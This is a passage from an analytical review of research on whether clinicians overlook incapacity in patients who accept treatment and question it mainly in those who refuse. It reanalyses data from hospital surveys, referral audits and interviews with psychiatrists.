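Etchells and colleagues had reported in 1997 that treating physicians' impressions of capacity were inaccurate, so the Lausanne researchers also tried a questionnaire. Patients answered nine questions about each of two invented cases, then the same nine about their own. The questionnaire identified 5 of the 14 patients who lacked capacity, no more than the residents had, and wrongly flagged 12 who had it. The Mini-Mental State Examination identified 8 but wrongly flagged 16. One patient scored 29 out of 30 on it but still lacked capacity. This patient had refused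 tests on a breast tumour because of delusional beliefs, which no memory test would have detected.

Despite their results, Fassassi and colleagues think that presuming capacity unless the patient refuses treatment or is obviously impaired may be the best policy available. They argue that it's hard to assess someone who has not yet faced a specific choice about their health. That is a good reason to wait until there is a decision to make, but not to wait for a refusal, because a patient who agrees to an operation has faced the same choice as one who refuses it.

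### Intensive care

Staff and researchers disagreed most in intensive care. Bertrand, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Disagreement Between Clinicians and Score in Decision-Making Capacity of Critically Ill Patients*, surveyed 19 French units, each on a single day. Physicians thought that 92 of the 206 patients (45%) had decision-making capacity. An independent observer using a score found capacity in only 34 (17%). Nurses and residents also overestimated capacity.

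Radigan reports in *Decision-Making Capacity in the ICU* that an intensive-care physician from outside the team gave each patient the Mini-Mental State Examination within an hour of the clinicians' judgments. Patients who scored under 20 counted as lacking capacity, and those who scored over 24 counted as having it. For scores from 20 to 24, the physician used the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, a questionnaire about capacity itself.

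At most 34 of the 92 patients the physicians credited can have passed the score, so at least 58 (63%) failed it. The reported kappa of 0.39 suggests that there were no mistakes in the other direction. If the physicians credited all 34 patients who passed, plus 58 who didn't, they agreed with the score on 148 of 206 patients, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.718 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} \approx 0.39$$

A single patient who passed the score but whom the physicians doubted would have brought kappa down to 0.37.

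Most of the disagreement concerned patients who scored between 10 and 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness with a maximum of 15. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that clinicians mistook being awake for being able to decide. *Admission to intensive care*, a review about very old patients, also warns against this mistake, and adds that capacity fluctuates a good deal in critical illness. Capacity has little time to change in an hour, so fluctuation probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

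The score is a bigger problem, because for most purposes it is a test of memory and attention, and a poor result doesn't establish incapacity. In Lausanne, the psychiatrist judged that 16 of the 24 patients who did badly on the same examination had capacity. Bertrand and colleagues also asked the clinicians about the patient's capacity in general, without naming a decision. The French physicians probably overestimated capacity, but by less than these numbers suggest.

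### Patients who had accepted treatment

The results so far don't separate patients who were accepting treatment from patients who were refusing it, so they don't show whether the patients whose incapacity staff missed were mostly accepting. That would be likely if refusal leads staff to question capacity, but this still needs to be shown.

The most direct evidence comes from *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* (Sugano, Okuyama and colleagues, 2015). The researchers studied patients aged 65 or over at a hospital in Nagoya, Japan, who had just learned that they had lymphoma or myeloma and were about to start chemotherapy or were in its first week. All the patients received the same explanation of the treatment. A psychiatrist then gave each a structured 12-item interview and rated them from 0 (entirely incompetent) to 4 (fully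 competent). Of 114 patients, 28 (25%) scored below 4. The patients' doctors, asked on the same day, thought that only three lacked capacity, all of whom were among the 28.

None of the 28 had refused the chemotherapy. Sugano and colleagues think the doctors may have overlooked their impairment for this reason, since a refusal might have prompted a more careful look. They also suggest that relatives, who often take a large part in medical decisions in Japan, may have covered for the patients. Their study can't separate these explanations. To show that doctors would have noticed the impairment after a refusal, it would have needed a group of equally impaired patients who had refused.

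The researchers report a kappa of −0.54 between the doctors and the interview, which can't be right. The doctors and the interview agreed on 89 of the 114 patients (the three, plus all 86 who scored 4), or 78%. Chance alone would give agreement on 74%, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.781 - 0.741}{1 - 0.741} \approx 0.15$$

This is still very low.

The cutoff is a more serious problem. Fourteen of the 28 scored 3, one step short of fully competent, and many clinicians would let such a patient decide. The interview also goes beyond the usual four abilities, covering whether patients want to get better and whether they keep responsibility for the decision. A patient who says "I'll leave it to you, doctor" may lose marks for a preference she is entitled to have. If only scores of 0 to 2 count as incapacity, 14 patients (12%) lacked capacity, and the doctors recognised at most three of them. However, the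 researchers had already excluded 14 people with severe cognitive impairment, who were the most likely to lack capacity.

Brain tumours often affect the abilities a patient needs to consent to having one removed. In *Recognition of mental incapacity when consenting patients with intracranial tumours for surgery*, Kerrigan, Dengu and colleagues reviewed the notes of patients who had brain-tumour surgery between October 2008 and October 2010 to see how often neurosurgeons had found incapacity. Such notes can't be used to identify patients whose incapacity the surgeons overlooked. In a later survey that could identify them, researchers themselves assessed 100 patients with suspected tumours before surgery and found that 25 lacked capacity. The neurosurgical team had recognised 13 of these and treated them under Scottish incapacity law. The surgeons were seeking consent from the other 12 as if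 it would be valid, though a few of them may have refused.

A simple screening test would have done better at finding them. Patients had a minute to name as many animals as they could, and 96% of those who lacked capacity scored low (about ten animals or fewer), as did 37% of those who had it. At these rates the test would flag 24 of the 25 incapable patients and about 28 of the 75 others. A surgeon could therefore use it to choose which patients to assess, but a low score would not be enough to justify overruling a patient's decision.

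According to Radigan, 71 patients in the French intensive-care survey consented to it in person because their physician thought they had capacity, and 41 of them (58%) then scored as lacking it. The scoring was harsh, and agreeing to answer some questions is a much smaller matter than agreeing to surgery, but their doctors had accepted their consent and acted on it.

A doctor holding a signed form needs to know how often patients who seem capable lack capacity. Sensitivity doesn't measure this, but the published counts allow at least a rough estimate.

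| Patients | Lacked capacity | Staff recognised | Lacked capacity among those staff thought capable | Bearing on patients who accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London medical wards | 50 of 159 | 12 of 50 | at least 26% | by inference |
| Lausanne medical ward (residents' opinions) | 14 of 157 | 5 of 14 | 6% | by inference |
| French intensive care | 172 of 206 | at most 114 of 172 | at least 63% | by inference, apart from the 71 who consented to the survey |
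| Brain-tumour surgery | 25 of 100 | 13 of 25 | at least 14% | fairly direct |
| Chemotherapy in Nagoya | 28 of 114 | 3 of 28 | 23% | direct |

The intensive-care row includes the plainly incapable patients, whom the London and Lausanne rows leave out, so its sensitivity looks higher than it should.

The Lausanne residents missed most of the patients who lacked capacity, yet only 6% of the patients they thought capable lacked it. This was mainly because incapacity was less common on their ward, where 9% of the patients the psychiatrist assessed lacked capacity, compared with 31% of those interviewed in London. If the same residents had worked on the London wards with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 23% of the patients they thought capable would have lacked capacity. How far a doctor can rely on an apparently capable patient's consent therefore depends at least as much on how common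 incapacity is on the ward as on how well the doctor judges capacity.

### Psychiatric patients who are not detained

In England and Wales, psychiatric inpatients who are not detained under mental health law are called informal patients. Many of them chose to come in, but a patient can be informal without having agreed to be there.

*Mental capacity to make decisions on treatment in people* (Owen, Richardson and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 350 consecutive admissions to acute psychiatric wards in London over 16 months. The researchers could assess capacity in 338 people, half of them within two days of admission, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Sixty per cent lacked capacity to decide about their treatment, including 97% of those with mania and 81% of those with schizophrenia. Of the detained patients, 86% lacked capacity, as did 39% (about 73) of the 188 informal patients.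 According to King's College London's *New study into decision-making capacity in patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals* (2008), over a third of the people who lacked capacity were being treated outside the law based on risk (the Mental Health Act).

A year later, in *Mental capacity and psychiatric in-patients*, Owen, Szmukler and colleagues looked more closely at 200 of these patients, whom a researcher had interviewed with the MacCAT-T. Forty-seven of the 200 (24%) were informal patients who lacked capacity. Another 73 were informal and had capacity, so 39% of the informal patients lacked it, the same proportion as in the full survey. This isn't a replication, because the full survey included these 200 patients.

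The researchers rated how far each patient went along with treatment, from 1 for complete rejection to 7 for active participation. Informal patients with capacity averaged 6.2, and those without it 4.7. The patients without capacity also reported more coercion over their admission (a median score of 3 compared with 1), more threats and other pressure, and less of a say in what happened. So patients who are not detained do not always agree to treatment. If any score below 5, the score for passive acceptance, counts as objecting, 18 of the 47 were objecting. If only outright rejection of some or all treatment counts, 3 were.

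That leaves 29 who lacked capacity and were accepting treatment, at least passively. Even if all 73 informal patients with capacity were also accepting it, 29 of the 102 accepting patients, or 28%, lacked capacity. If only the three who rejected treatment count as refusing, the share rises to at least 38%. These are among the most direct estimates available of incapacity among patients who accept treatment, but they come from a few wards in a deprived part of one city. The scale also records how patients behaved towards treatment in general, not how they answered a specific proposal.

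Owen and colleagues then compared the detained patients with the informal ones. Among people who lacked capacity, the two groups had the same average level of symptoms, but the detained patients were less willing to accept treatment, averaging 2.6 on the seven-point scale against 4.7 for the informal patients. They were also more likely to have been violent recently and to be unable to recognise their symptoms as signs of illness. Among people who had capacity, refusal was the only one of these factors associated with detention. Owen and colleagues conclude that detention results mainly from the clinical team's belief that someone needs treatment, combined with that person's resistance.

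This shows that two people who were equally ill and equally unable to decide could receive different legal protection because one of them resisted more. A detained patient at least knows that someone has overruled her and can challenge the decision. But detention isn't an assessment of capacity, so the pattern of detention doesn't establish that doctors doubt the capacity only of patients who refuse. A routine capacity check wouldn't necessarily have identified the informal patients. Brown and colleagues found a recorded capacity assessment for fewer than 10% of psychiatric inpatients, and *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity* reports 34.9% in a later London sample.

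Other surveys give lower figures for patients who come in voluntarily. A few years earlier, researchers interviewed 112 newly admitted patients on the same London wards. Of the 76 voluntary patients, 19 (25%) lacked capacity. The study excluded anyone unable to consent to research, which probably removed some of the most impaired patients. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, a review by Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), includes an Italian study that found low capacity in 30% of voluntary patients. Italian studies found it in about 76% of involuntary patients.

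In the earlier London survey, 57 of the 76 voluntary patients (75%) had capacity. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a review of research on drug treatment, wrongly cites the survey as evidence that 90.5% of them did. That figure is the proportion of patients with capacity who were voluntary (57 of 63). The mistake lowers the apparent rate of incapacity among voluntary patients from one in four to about one in ten.

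### How far to trust the counts

Reviews that pool these surveys have produced rather different results. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, combined 58 studies and estimated that 34% of patients in medical settings (95% confidence interval 25% to 44%) and 45% in psychiatric settings (39% to 51%) lacked capacity. They report no significant difference between the two settings (p = 0.92), which is hard to reconcile with their confidence intervals, since these barely overlap and imply a p-value nearer 0.06.

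*Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson, 2011) reported a lower rate of incapacity among general medical inpatients, 26%, and found that clinicians recognised 42% of those patients. Cartwright and colleagues still quoted both figures in 2026. Okai and colleagues had earlier found a median rate of 29% among psychiatric patients, well below the 45% that Lepping and colleagues found.

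Averages like these combine studies of very different patients and decisions. In *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018) found that only 31% of 84 inpatients with schizophrenia and related psychoses had capacity to decide about treatment. Some of those who lacked it could still decide whether to take part in research. The proportion with capacity will be different on a ward that also treats depression.

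Researchers also have to get permission for these surveys from people who may be unable to give it. In Lausanne they asked relatives or the general practitioner when a patient's capacity was profoundly impaired, and in Nagoya they combined the patient's spoken agreement with a relative's written consent. A survey that requires the patient's own valid consent will exclude people who lack capacity. Some patients also decline to take part. In the closer London study, the people whom the researcher didn't interview refused treatment more often than those he did. This could distort an estimate for the whole ward, but it matters less for an estimate about patients who accept treatment.

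The number of missed patients also depends on the reference standard, which was one psychiatrist's opinion in Lausanne and largely a memory test in French intensive care. Marcó-García and colleagues describe a sample of 215 Irish inpatients in which 1.9% (4 people) lacked capacity by a strict reading of the MacCAT-T and 34.9% (75 people) by the criteria in Irish law. *End-of-life decision-making capacity in an elderly patient with schizophrenia and terminal cancer*, a case report, warns that formal assessments can find incapacity where there is none. Perhaps the ward staff were right about many of the patients they supposedly missed, and the researchers were too strict.

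Most of the missed patients in Nagoya may well have been borderline, since half of the 28 were one step short of full marks, and the researchers there may simply have been stricter than the staff. But "borderline" is a poor description of the informal patients in London who lacked capacity. They had as many symptoms as the detained patients who lacked it, and they averaged 4.2 on a measure of whether they could recognise those symptoms as signs of illness, against 9.3 for informal patients with capacity. The interviewers did ask for more evidence of ability when a decision carried more risk, so a different interviewer might have judged that some of them had capacity. But most of these patients were quite unwell, and most were taking the treatment their doctors recommended.

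## Audits of which patients get assessed

If clinicians overlook incapacity in patients who agree with them, their records should contain few assessments of those patients. Researchers can check this by auditing a hospital's notes, counting the capacity assessments or requests for them, and recording what led to each. An audit can show whom clinicians choose to assess, but it can't measure how common incapacity is, because they assess only a small minority of patients.

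### Requests to hospital psychiatrists

Kornfeld and colleagues (2009), in *Psychiatric Evaluation of Mental Capacity in the General Hospital*, studied requests for psychiatric consultations at a New York teaching hospital over three periods between 2003 and 2006. The medical and surgical wards requested consultations for 970 patients, including 97 (10%) whose capacity they wanted evaluated. Of those 97, 62 (64%) were refusing a procedure or medication, or threatening to leave against medical advice.

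Another five patients were refusing to go into a nursing home. Kornfeld and colleagues listed them separately, but they were also turning down a recommendation, and including them raises the share of refusals to 69%. Few patients on the list, if any, seem to have been simply agreeing with the doctor. The most likely are four whose doctors asked about consent to a do-not-resuscitate order. There may be others among the 11 requests about discharge planning and the dozen with vague labels.

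In five earlier reports, refusing or leaving accounted for between 26% and 83% of requests, with a mean of 44%. Hospitals may really differ that much, but researchers also sort requests differently. *A prospective multicenter study of competency evaluations by psychiatric consultation services* (Masand, Bouckoms and colleagues, 1998) covered 88 consultations at three centres. Sixteen concerned leaving against advice and 24 refusing care, but some fell into more than one category, so the combined share could be anywhere from 27% to 45%. The largest category, with 33 consultations, was whether patients could look after themselves. Some of those patients may well have been disagreeing with their doctors about going home.

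Farnsworth (1990), in *Competency evaluations in a general hospital*, described 90 requests for competency evaluations from 1983 to 1986. Most came after a patient had refused a doctor's recommendation about treatment or about where to go next. *Psychiatric Illness and Medical Decision-Making Capacity* (2020) describes a similar pattern three decades later at a community hospital in Queens, New York. Of 98 requests, 69 (70%) concerned patients who wanted to leave (37) or were refusing medication, tests or procedures (32).

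The psychiatrists in Queens began their audit because they kept hearing ward doctors propose a capacity evaluation for anyone with a "psych history" who refused treatment or wanted to go home. A psychiatric history turned out to be a poor guide to incapacity. Among the patients who lacked capacity, 35% had a past psychiatric diagnosis (dementia and delirium were counted separately), compared with 46% of those who had capacity. Current dementia, delirium or a similar disorder was a much better guide, present in 48% of the patients who lacked capacity and 11% of those who had it. Confused patients can accept treatment as easily as refuse it, so doctors who waited for a refusal were ignoring a more useful sign.

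British evidence of this kind is thinner. Ranjith and Hotopf (2004), in *‘Refusing treatment—please see’*, found 35 capacity referrals in a year at one teaching hospital, most commonly about consent to a therapeutic procedure. That category doesn't distinguish patients who had agreed from those who had refused, so it can't establish on its own that refusal tends to prompt referrals, although other researchers cite the audit as evidence of this and its title reads like a referral note.

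### Refusals that had little to do with capacity

Two senior psychiatrists on Kornfeld's team reviewed the hospital records and judged what each of the 97 requests had required. In 31 cases (32%), an opinion on capacity was enough. In 30 (31%), the psychiatrist also had to treat the patient or help the family and staff. The other 36 (37%) needed no capacity assessment, and the proportion was the same among patients who were refusing or threatening to leave.

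One of the 36 was a 35-year-old woman with AIDS who would not let staff take blood. She told the psychiatrist that she would cooperate more if people spoke to her politely, and that she had severe diarrhoea and painful sores. After the staff dealt with her complaints, she let them take the blood. In another case, a Spanish-speaking man with kidney failure had refused dialysis and a heart investigation. A psychiatrist who spoke to him through an interpreter found that he had capacity and was very frightened. He accepted both procedures after his family supported him and he took a drug for anxiety.

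In 1973, Albert and Kornfeld described patients at the same hospital who threatened to leave. Doctors then usually asked the psychiatrist for help with such a patient. Thirty years later, doctors asked for a capacity evaluation in all 97 requests, and none worded the request as a plea for help with a difficult problem. So doctors were calling psychiatrists about refusals before they framed them as questions of capacity. Some requests that now seem to express doubt about a patient's capacity are probably still requests for help with a dispute, worded in more legal terms.

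This makes the high share of refusers a little less alarming, since a frightened patient may benefit from seeing a psychiatrist. It also weakens the idea that doctors refer refusers because they have noticed signs of incapacity. In more than a third of cases, the psychiatrists didn't think capacity was in question.

Kornfeld and colleagues report that the psychiatrists resolved 88% of the refusals and threats to leave. They counted a case as a success if the patient stayed in hospital or accepted treatment, so a patient with capacity who considered the advice and went home counted as a failure. The 88% therefore does not measure how often anyone judged patients' capacity correctly.

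### When a patient wants to leave

It would be natural to expect ward doctors to doubt everyone who disagrees with them. The New York records contain some evidence against this. For 75 of the patients, Kornfeld and colleagues knew what both the referring doctor and the psychiatrist thought:

| | Psychiatrist: lacks capacity | Psychiatrist: has capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Referring doctor: lacks capacity | 41 | 10 |
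| Referring doctor: has capacity | 15 | 9 |

The referring doctor and the psychiatrist agreed in 50 of the 75 cases (67%). The kappa was 0.19, hardly better than that among Marson's physicians when they judged patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. The psychiatrist agreed 80% of the time when the referring doctor thought the patient lacked capacity, but only 37.5% of the time when the doctor thought the patient had it.

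Seven of the 15 patients (47%) whom only the doctor judged to have capacity were threatening to leave, compared with one of the ten whom only the psychiatrist judged to have it. Kornfeld and colleagues thought the sample too small for a statistical test. Fisher's exact test, which works for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance.

If the difference is real, one explanation is that doctors may find it convenient to judge that a troublesome patient has capacity, because the patient can then leave. Kornfeld and colleagues mention this explanation, which earlier writers had also proposed, and add that doctors may be reluctant to keep someone in hospital by force. Doctors remain responsible for a patient who refuses dialysis but stays in hospital, so finding that this patient has capacity doesn't bring the same relief. On this account, refusal leads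 doctors to assess capacity, but their conclusion depends partly on whether it would free them from caring for a difficult patient.

The effect can't be large overall. In Kornfeld and colleagues' study, the referring doctors found capacity in 24 patients and the psychiatrists in 19, a ratio of about 1.3. These figures contradict the paper's statement that the doctors were more than twice as likely to record that patients had capacity. The two groups mostly disagreed about *which* patients had it.

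Masand and colleagues found a similar rate of agreement between doctor and psychiatrist, 61 of 88 patients (69%), but the patients on whom the two agreed were more likely to leave against advice. This doesn't refute the idea of convenient capacity, because patients are more likely to leave if both doctors think they should be allowed to, and Kornfeld's figures concern threats to leave, many of which were not carried out.

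The table also shows that for 24 of the 75 patients, nearly a third, the doctor asked for an evaluation while believing that the patient had capacity. Some of these doctors may have wanted a second signature before letting the patient go home. A doctor who thinks a consenting patient has capacity would hardly ever ask for an evaluation.

### Psychiatric wards and emergency departments

Counts of requests to psychiatrists leave out the capacity assessments that clinicians do themselves, but the records of an entire mental health trust should include them. In such records from south London, Brown and colleagues found an assessment in 9.8% of 17,744 psychiatric admissions, but in only 4.1% of informal admissions (433 of 10,608).

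The second figure may be too low, because their breakdown by legal status adds up to 1,432 assessments, but they found 1,732. They also counted assessments by the patient's legal status on the day, and 637 were of patients who were informal at the time. Even if all of these patients stayed informal throughout their admission, the share would be only 6.0%, compared with at least 14% for detained patients.

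Selective questioning may explain part of this gap, since detained patients resist treatment more, but the law also explains part of it. Once a detained patient has been on medication for three months, a doctor must certify whether he is able to consent to it. Among patients detained for treatment, 353 of the 1,539 held longer than three months (23%) had a capacity assessment recorded in their notes. By subtraction, only 154 of the 2,201 held for less time (7%) had one, barely more than among informal patients. But 14% of patients detained on a shorter order, for assessment, also had a capacity assessment, and the three-month rule did not apply to them. Legal status is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what the patient said about treatment, which Brown and colleagues did not record. They list whether refusal makes an assessment more likely as one of the questions their study leaves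 unanswered.

Clinicians found that half of the patients they assessed while informal (320 of 637) lacked capacity. Owen and colleagues' survey of the same trust found that 39% of informal patients lacked it. So the clinicians, who chose whom to assess, found incapacity only slightly more often than they might have by choosing at random. This comparison is rough because the assessments in the notes covered many kinds of decision. Clinicians also tend to find incapacity less often than researchers do, which would make their choice of patients look closer to random than it was.

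Over the 45 months of the study, the share of admissions with an assessment rose from 5% to over 17%, while the share of assessed patients who lacked capacity fell by about 0.4 percentage points a month. Brown and colleagues suggest that clinicians at first assessed people mostly when incapacity was obvious, and later assessed them more routinely.

In *Capacity in vacuo*, Spencer, Wilson and colleagues (2017) did record whether patients agreed with what staff proposed. They audited the liaison psychiatry team at King's College Hospital in London, which sees patients in the emergency department and on the general wards. In three separate months between 2011 and 2013, the team received 949 referrals and recorded 72 capacity assessments. In 32 of the 72 (44%), the patient agreed. In the other 40, the patient objected, could not express a choice, or had no choice recorded in the notes.

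Clinicians do sometimes assess people who agree. Nurses assessed 21 patients, of whom 15 agreed (71%), while doctors assessed 51, of whom 17 agreed (33%). Other hospital teams requested second opinions, usually after a refusal, and doctors gave all of them. The team also assessed people who were about to enter a psychiatric hospital. The Care Quality Commission recommended at the time that everyone in that position be assessed, whatever they wanted, which may be why so many agreeing patients were included.

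The mix also changed from month to month. Patients who agreed made up 24% of those assessed in the first month and about half in each of the other two, while the share of assessments about medical care fell from 81% to 33%. The questioning of capacity would have looked much more selective to an auditor who saw only the first month than to one who saw only the last.

Spencer and colleagues found that 6 of the 32 agreeing patients lacked capacity (19%), compared with 30 of the 40 who weren't agreeing (75%). After they allowed for the assessor's profession and the seriousness of the decision, the odds of a finding of incapacity were about 22 times as high for patients who weren't agreeing (95% confidence interval 4 to 119), so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Spencer and colleagues suspect that clinicians were partly judging the outcome of the decision rather than the ability to make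 it. But they also expected a strong association, because other teams usually send them a refusing patient when those teams already suspect a mental disorder and the refusal could do serious harm. Both explanations could be true, and they can't be told apart from the notes, particularly since only 10 of the 72 assessments recorded the full statutory criteria.

Auditors can also be selective, checking for capacity assessments only when patients refused. Fundira, Jalloh and Krishnan (2026), in *Improving Capacity Assessments for Treatment Refusal in Psychiatry*, reviewed the notes of 18 adults admitted to a psychiatric hospital in Stafford, England. Staff had offered each of them a physical examination, blood tests and an ECG. Thirteen patients agreed to everything and five refused at least one item. The reviewers looked for recorded capacity assessments only among the five who refused, and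 found none. They included the other 13 only as context.

They recommend building prompts about capacity into the admission forms. If the prompts apply only after a refusal, a patient who holds out an arm without knowing what the needle is for will still go unassessed. It would be excessive to interview everyone formally before a blood test, but it would also be excessive to do so for most people who decline one.

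None of the five refusals in the Stafford audit led to a recorded capacity assessment, which suggests that refusal does not always prompt one. With only five patients, the true rate of recorded assessment after a refusal could still be as high as about half, and staff may have judged capacity without writing it down. The stakes were also low, since a missed heart tracing is unlikely to alarm a doctor as much as a missed operation.

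### Unequal questioning by ethnicity

At a large American city hospital, researchers compared patients who had a psychiatric capacity consultation in 2018 or 2019 with everyone admitted in those years. Black patients made up 43% of the consultations and 18% of the 60,707 admissions. White patients made up 28% of the consultations and 53% of the admissions. Doctors were therefore about four and a half times as likely, per admission, to request a capacity consultation for a Black patient as for a white one. Hispanic patients were somewhat over-represented (26% of consultations and 21% of admissions), and Asian patients were under-represented (3% and 9%).

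Brown and colleagues' figures show a smaller difference in the same direction. Staff recorded a capacity assessment in 8.2% of admissions for white patients, 14.1% for Black African patients and 13.5% for Black Caribbean patients. The figures for South Asian and East Asian patients were close to those for white patients.

Neither comparison adjusts for diagnosis, age or how ill people were. In south London, staff assessed 14.0% of patients with schizophrenia and 6.5% of those with depression and related disorders, so differences in diagnosis between ethnic groups could explain some of the gap. Okai and colleagues found seven studies that looked for a link between ethnicity and incapacity in psychiatric patients. Six found none, and in the seventh the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for psychotic illness. Ethnicity by itself is therefore not a good reason to expect incapacity.

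Verdicts in the American hospital did not differ significantly by ethnicity. From the published counts, psychiatrists found that 35 of the 75 Black patients (47%) and 27 of the 49 white patients (55%) lacked capacity. If doctors had been questioning Black patients' capacity on much flimsier grounds, a considerably smaller proportion of them should have turned out to lack it. The difference is slight and the numbers are small, so these figures don't settle whether doctors did this. If incapacity was about equally common in both groups across the hospital, the similar verdicts also imply that doctors were overlooking more of it among their white patients.

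Different refusal rates could produce a gap like this even if doctors treated every refuser alike. Patients who have reason to distrust hospitals may refuse treatment more often, and if doctors mostly question the capacity of patients who refuse, they will question these patients' capacity more often too. Testing this would require a count of how many patients in each group refused treatment, which the researchers didn't have. The reasons given for the assessment requests are of limited help. About 25% of requests for Black patients and 31% of requests for white patients concerned leaving against medical advice.

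Psychiatrists found that 95 of the 181 patients lacked capacity, but treatment did not change for 28 of the 95, and in 16 of those 28 cases the ward did what the patient had wanted. In another 51 consultations (28%), the psychiatrist put off the question or decided that it was really about something else. Having one's capacity doubted can be distressing, and for quite a few of these patients it served no purpose.

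### How much likelier a refuser is to be referred

Kornfeld and colleagues don't report how many of the hospital's patients refused something, so the 64% share of referrals doesn't by itself show that doctors single out refusers. If 64% of all the hospital's patients had been refusing something, doctors would have been referring refusers and everyone else at the same rate.

Suppose that 5% of patients refuse. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, 500 refuse and 9,500 don't. If doctors make 100 capacity requests and 64 are about refusers, they refer 64 of the 500 (12.8%) and 36 of the 9,500 (0.38%), so a refuser is about 34 times as likely to be referred. In general, if refusers make up a share $s$ of the referrals and a share $r$ of all patients, then

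$$\text{ratio of referral rates} = \frac{s/r}{(1-s)/(1-r)}$$

The total number of requests cancels out. The next table gives the ratio for Kornfeld's 64% and for the lowest, mean and highest shares in the earlier reports.

| Share of referrals about refusers | 5% of patients refuse | 10% refuse | 20% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 6.7 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 44% | 15 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 64% | 34 | 16 | 7.1 |
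| 83% | 93 | 44 | 20 |

Patients who refuse are more likely to be referred in every cell, but the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 93. Counting refusals could remove most of the uncertainty, and is tedious but not difficult. An auditor would also have to decide what counts as a refusal, since a patient who skips a tablet and a patient who turns down an amputation have both refused.

Even when the ratio is high, most refusals may go unquestioned. The American city hospital had about 3 capacity consultations per 1,000 admissions. At that rate, if 5% of patients refused and refusals prompted 64% of consultations, a psychiatrist would assess fewer than 4% of the refusers. The treating doctor may have assessed others alone, but referral audits omit these assessments. They also omit agreeing patients whom a ward doctor recognised as incapable and treated in consultation with the family, without a referral.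 If that happens often, the ratios in the table exaggerate how much doctors neglect the capacity of people who agree.

It is also reasonable to pay more attention to refusers, because more of them lack capacity. Okai and colleagues cite five studies in which psychiatric patients who refused treatment were more often judged incapable than those who accepted it, and they list refusal among the strongest risk factors for incapacity. On general wards, Katz, Abbey and colleagues (1995) found that 25 of 41 patients (61%) referred over their competence to refuse medical treatment were not competent. A doctor had already been worried enough to refer these patients, so the figure for all refusers is probably lower. The association may also be partly circular. Okai and colleagues suggest that clinicians might equate refusing with incapacity and accepting with capacity. Researchers conducting structured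 interviews might do the same.

Even if the association between refusal and incapacity is entirely genuine, it can justify only a limited difference in referral rates. If doctors referred patients solely because they lacked capacity, and noticed incapacity equally well in refusers and in everyone else, the ratio of referral rates would equal the ratio of incapacity rates. Since at most 100% of refusers can lack capacity, a ratio of 34 would require incapacity in fewer than 3% of the patients who weren't refusing. In the ward surveys, the rate among patients accepting treatment was several times that, at least 12% in Nagoya and about 28% among informal psychiatric patients in London.

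If 20% of patients refuse, the ratio is only about 7, and incapacity could explain it if fewer than 14% of the other patients lacked capacity. That is possible on a ward with few confused patients. Doctors may also reasonably refer more refusers to a psychiatrist, because overriding a refusal is a graver step than accepting consent and warrants a second opinion. The treating doctor would still need to check that the patients who agreed had understood the question.

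## Interviews and experiments on whether the patient's answer sways the assessor

The audit at King's College Hospital did not show whether incapacity leads patients to refuse or refusal leads assessors to find incapacity. To find out, researchers have to ask assessors how they decide, watch them at work, or change a patient's answer while keeping everything else the same.

### Liaison psychiatrists on their hardest cases

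Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult Capacity Cases*, interviewed 26 liaison psychiatrists, 13 in England, 10 in Scotland and 3 in New Zealand. The researchers asked each of them to recall one or two patients whose capacity had been hard to judge, and collected 73 cases in interviews of about an hour. Some cases were hard because the psychiatrist couldn't tell whether illness was driving the decision, and others because the patient wouldn't talk or because ethical principles conflicted. The psychiatrists also described bias in themselves and others.

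Several psychiatrists said that the team asking for their opinion had wanted a particular verdict because of the outcome it would lead to. One team had looked after a motherless young man with a chronic illness for years, and now wanted to know whether he could make decisions about the end of his life. The psychiatrist suspected that they hoped for a finding of incapacity so that they could decide for him. The difficult part turned out to be helping the team accept his decisions and his death, rather than assessing his capacity.

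Another psychiatrist described the opposite pressure. Ward staff sometimes let patients who were angry and hard to manage discharge themselves without calling a psychiatrist, even though drugs or withdrawal had probably impaired the patients' judgment. This fits weak evidence from the New York records that doctors may judge that patients who want to leave have capacity.

Risk also affected the verdict, and several psychiatrists thought it should. In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and the psychiatrist found that she had capacity, though her own abilities may not have changed. The staff had made mealtimes more flexible in the meantime, but the psychiatrist felt that the lower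 risk had mattered too.

A patient's answer can have the same effect, because it changes the risk. Refusing dialysis is usually far more dangerous than accepting it, so a psychiatrist who demands more ability for riskier choices will doubt the capacity of more patients who refuse, even without any prejudice against patients who disagree. Some of the psychiatrists demanded stronger evidence of ability instead of more ability. Others were uneasy about this approach because it seemed to make patients prove a capacity that the law presumes they have.

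One psychiatrist was unusually frank about questioning capacity selectively. When someone has taken an overdose and is refusing treatment, this psychiatrist sets capacity aside and tries to find out what is wrong and how to help. The psychiatrist returns to the question of capacity if the patient still refuses, but if the patient now agrees, "a capacity framework is not required".

This is humane and probably harmless in most emergencies, since a doctor could usually give the same treatment to a patient who lacked capacity. But a patient who was too distressed to refuse an hour ago may still be too distressed to consent. Calming down could restore her capacity or just make her more compliant. The psychiatrist would have to ask her a few questions to know which had happened.

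None of the cases that Kane and colleagues describe seems to involve a patient who simply accepted the doctors' recommendation. But the researchers had asked for hard cases, and a patient who agrees may not seem like one, so psychiatrists may still see such patients. Because the researchers asked for hard cases, the interviews also can't show how often teams push for a verdict.

Kane and colleagues think the psychiatrists' awareness of these pitfalls counts against the common picture of doctors as paternalists, but it is weak evidence. The team recruited them through professional email lists and conferences, half of them also did court or independent assessments, and they were talking to another psychiatrist about their own objectivity. People can report only the biases they have noticed, and the Maudsley raters noticed their leniency towards agreeing patients only after they had finished.

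### Watching discharge decisions

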